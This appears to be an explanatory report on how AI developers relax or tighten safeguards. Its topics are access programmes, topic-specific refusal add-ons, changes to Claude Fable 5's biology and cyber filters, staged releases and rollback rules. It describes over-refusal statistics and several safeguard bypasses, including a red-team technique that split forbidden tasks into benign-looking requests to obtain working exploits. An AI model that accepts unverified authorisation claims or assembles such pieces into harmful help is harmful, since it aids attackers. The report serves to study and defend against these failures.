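An AI developer can select low-risk uses by topic. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table shows how it intended the filters on Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model in mid-2026, to treat each category. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

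| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share out of caution |
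| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow |

In high-risk dual-use cases, the developer needs to know who is asking as well as the topic. Breaking into a network, for example, is routine work for a security tester with the owner's permission but a crime for anyone else.

People can lie about that, whereas the result of a tumour's gene test doesn't depend on what the patient says. Models are poor at spotting such lies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Staff therefore need to check credentials before the conversation starts.

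### Access programmes for professionals

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does this for biology. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while all its other safeguards stay in place. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. By November, researchers could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

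In an earlier safeguards report, Anthropic described how it vetted users by hand before exempting them from some filters. It looked at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

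Vetting can greatly reduce the share of users who intend harm. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them intend harm. If the developer rejects 95% of those 100 and 20% of everyone else, it admits 5 dangerous users among about 80,000, and their share falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16,000. That would be excellent for fraud or crude content, but 5 people may be too many when the risk is a biological weapon. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring users after admitting them.

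The same vetting turns away almost 20,000 honest applicants. They are likely to come from small or unfamiliar institutions, or from ineligible countries. Mythos 5.1, for example, was available only to a set of US organisations at its launch. A developer that measures over-refusal only among admitted users would not count these applicants.

The people who get lighter safeguards through an access programme differ from those who don't, so the programme isn't a trial. When more qualified people apply than the programme can take, the developer could admit them in random order and compare those already admitted with those still waiting. This would give a fair estimate of how much the lighter safeguards help researchers, although misuse would probably be too rare to compare between the two groups.

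### Relaxing the training for one field

Developers can easily lift filters for one topic, but a model that has learned to refuse will often still refuse after the filters are gone. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the learned refusals. The developer trains a small add-on for each field, keeps it on its own servers, and loads it only for users whose credentials it has checked.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1, an open model, refused expert questions in three hazardous fields, and how often it refused general harmful requests, such as those involving violence or hate.

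| Field allowed | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Each add-on gave access to its own field but also weakened protection elsewhere. A chemist with the chemistry add-on could get past the model's refusals on about a quarter of the biology questions, compared with 7% before. The cybersecurity add-on reduced protection against general harmful requests by 14 points. All three add-ons would fail if the margin were 2 points for everything outside the authorised field.

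An existing method did much worse, with refusals of cybersecurity questions falling to about 50% when it allowed chemistry. The expert questions come from a multiple-choice exam, so a model that answers them isn't necessarily giving dangerous instructions. But the results show why a developer that relaxes training for one profession should test protection on every other topic.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

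In 2026, the developer of Claude Fable 5 lightened the model's safeguards by changing its classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. The changes did not involve the model's safety training.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. When the filter triggered, a less capable Claude model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Users affected by a false alarm therefore still got an answer, though with some loss of quality. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic said that any of these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

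On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter. It had consulted experts, rewritten the rules that the filter learns from, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get help with symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The change was similar to reducing treatment only for low-risk patients.

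A de-escalation trial would also need evidence of how well the new filter still protects against harmful requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The main text of the announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests and no margin for how many more misses the company would have accepted.

The drop in fallbacks can't fill that gap. For example, suppose the old filter fired 1,000 times and 60 of those requests needed blocking.

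| Fallbacks | Old filter | New filter A | New filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that need blocking | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless requests | 940 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Filters A and B both cut fallbacks by 85%, but B lets through a third of the requests that the old filter rightly stopped. In September, Anthropic instead described the 85% as a fall in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is a better measure of the benefit because it leaves out requests that should be blocked, but it still doesn't measure how many of those requests the filter misses.

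The August change was still probably right. A filter that blocks people's questions about their blood tests can't be preventing much harm, and Anthropic left its safeguards on the most dangerous topics unchanged. Anthropic also has a reason to keep miss rates private, since a list of weak spots would help attackers. But it could give the figures to an outside evaluator, who could confirm publicly that the new filter had met a margin fixed in advance.

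### Changes to the cybersecurity filter

Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a filter stricter. When Fable 5 launched, an outside partner found that the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 public techniques for getting round safeguards, according to The Hacker News (2026). Amazon researchers then found a technique that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

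Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass, because weaker models could do the same things. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic gave no figure for that increase. In August, the public got a figure for the effect on harmless use, but none for protection.

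The evidence for Fable 5.1, released in September, was more balanced. The system card reports that the model's cyber filters caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's main test, and that the model resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. The first result is stronger if the test included more examples. By the rule of three, catching all of 300 examples would rule out a miss rate above about 1%. In a separate test on finding flaws in compiled software, Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some harmful requests, so at least that test could detect a weaker filter.

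Anthropic reported about 60% fewer false positives, but part of that drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, and 35 of those cases were searches that the new rules allow. If better accuracy removes another 25, the total falls by 60%, but the drop among the 65 cases where the rules stayed the same is only 38%.

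Making a filter more accurate and loosening its rules can both help users, but they need different evidence. A more accurate filter should still catch the harmful requests that the old one caught. Loosening the rules requires an argument that the newly permitted help is safe, which measuring accuracy can't provide. The developer can separate the two changes by running the old and new filters on the same requests and labelling each request under both the old and new rules.

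Anthropic described the 60% reduction both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The two numbers could differ because interventions include correct blocks.

### A staged release

Safety training can follow the same gradual path, with a proper comparison at each step. A developer might proceed like this:

1. Run the offline trial, and continue only if the lighter arm meets its margins and reduces over-refusal.
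2. Give the lighter version to a random 1% of accounts and follow another random 1% that keep the heavier one.
3. Monitor both groups in the same way, and widen the release to 10% and then 50% if the results are good.
4. Restore the heavier version for everyone if the results cross a limit set in advance.

Releasing the lighter version to a small share of traffic first limits the harm it can do. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, and the lighter version gives harmful help one extra time per 100 of them. Releasing it to all traffic would produce 100 extra harmful answers a day, while releasing it to 1% of traffic would produce one.

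The developer should assign each account to one version, because if the version varied by message, a user could resend a request until it reached the lighter one. Determined attackers can still open several accounts, so a partial release gives much less protection against them than its size suggests. With ten accounts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of reaching the lighter version during a 1% release, 65% during a 10% release and 99.9% during a 50% release.

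Almost all real requests are harmless, unlike those in the offline trial, so false alarms can outnumber harmful answers during monitoring. In the 1% release, each group sends about 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful requests a day. If the heavier version complies with 3% of the harmful ones, it gives 3 harmful answers a day. A judge model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges adds 99 false alarms. People therefore have to check the flagged answers, without knowing which version produced them, before the developer counts any.

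Reviewers should also look at accounts over time. The system card describes how Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, split forbidden tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. It did this in ten sessions, and in four of them it got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. Monitoring that judged each answer separately could have missed all ten sessions. The result also shows a limit of selecting by topic, since an attacker can sometimes build a high-risk task out of low-risk pieces.

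### When to restore the heavier version

The offline trial puts the burden of proof on the lighter version. After release, the developer should restore the heavier version on much weaker evidence, because a false alarm causes only some extra refusals while staff investigate.

A simple rule is to go back to the heavier version if at least 60 of the first 100 confirmed harmful answers across the two groups came from the lighter one. In the example, collecting 100 would take about two weeks if monitoring caught every harmful answer.

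| True harmful compliance in the lighter group (heavier group: 3%) | Chance that the rule restores the heavier version |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 4% | 32% |
| 4.5% | 54% |
| 6% | 93% |

The rule reliably catches a doubling but misses most one-point losses, so it can't replace the offline trial. It is useful for problems the trial couldn't have included, such as an attack invented after the release.

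Some failures are serious enough that a single case should prompt action. For example, one confirmed answer that gave real help with a weapon would justify returning to the heavier safeguards at once. Anthropic has similarly promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a bypass of its cyber safeguards belongs to the most severe class.

The developer also needs the old version ready to run. Anthropic announced its stricter cyber filter 18 days after the export controls took effect, which would be a long time to leave a dangerous model online. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't use a rule for restoring safeguards, because people will keep their downloaded copies. It should complete every other stage before releasing the weights, or stay with the heavier training.

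### Small losses that add up

Acceptable losses can add up if each trial compares a new version with the last one instead of the original. Medical researchers call this biocreep. With a margin of Δ and $k$ trials in a row, the total loss can reach

$$k \times \Delta$$

Five trials that each allow 1 point can therefore lose 5 points without any trial having failed.

A full 5-point loss is very unlikely, because a version that is worse by exactly the margin passes only 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses are the greater danger, because a version that is half a point worse will usually pass a 1-point test if the trial is large enough, and five such steps add up to a loss of 2.5 points.

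Anthropic's results show that the choice of comparison can matter. The system card gives each model's harmful compliance rate across 16 policy areas and seven languages, measured without the extra filters, so the figures reflect training. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model), the rate was 3.06% for Fable 5, 3.66% for Opus 5, which came out later, and 5.33% for Fable 5.1.

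If the margin is 2.5 points (an illustrative choice) and the published error ranges are 95% intervals, Fable 5.1 would pass against Opus 5, because the upper limit for the loss is about 2.4 points. It would fail against Fable 5, where the limit is about 3.0 points.

The models differ in much more than their amount of safety training. The loss may also be less serious than it looks. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave related details, such as how to inject more safely, and Anthropic graded such answers strictly.

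With the system prompt used on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, by contrast, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had almost the same harmful compliance rate (0.46% and 0.47%), while over-refusal fell from 0.59% to 0.34%. A successful de-escalation would look like this. A business that builds on the model without a similar prompt would get the weaker protection, so a developer should track losses of protection separately for each way of using the model.

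Comparing every new version with the original standard prevents biocreep only if the total margin stays the same. If the first lighter version uses up 0.6 points of a 1-point margin, the next one has only 0.4 points left.

Over several years, the original model will become a poor comparison because newer models are more capable. The developer should therefore keep the original training data and settings as well as the finished model, and reuse the data and settings on each new base model. Each trial then needs an extra round of safety training, but both arms start from the same base model.

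Comparing a lighter version only with the original can also miss the loss of later improvements. Suppose the original's rate of harmful help was 4%, later work cut it to 2%, and a new lighter version has a rate of 4.5%. The lighter version could pass a test that allows a 1-point increase over the original, even though it gives harmful help more than twice as often as the version people are using. The developer should also require it to pass against the best version so far.

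### Competitors as a moving standard

The standard can also drift because of what other companies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for models that could contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A clause on marginal risk allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI may have changed or dropped the clause since.

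There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, since refusing dangerous help that people can already get elsewhere prevents little harm and still inconveniences honest users. But the clause makes the least careful company the reference point. If OpenAI's harmful compliance rate were 1% and a competitor's were 10%, OpenAI could let its rate rise to 8% and still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk might rule that out, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Two companies with the same clause couldn't push each other below the weaker one's level, but each new, more careless competitor could allow both to go lower.

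Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI judges whether a model gives dangerous help with biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't move as AI improves. Anthropic's draft severity scale uses a reference point that moves as other tools improve. It would rate a bypass that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, as more severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it, than today, when every scanner detects it and the score is zero.

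A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a bypass, because it measures what an attacker gains now, but it is a bad basis for a series of de-escalation trials. A developer could relax its safeguards every year, find each time that the change added little to what attackers could already get, and never measure how much protection it had given up since the start. A developer that wants to take competitors into account can report that comparison separately and leave the original standard and margin unchanged.
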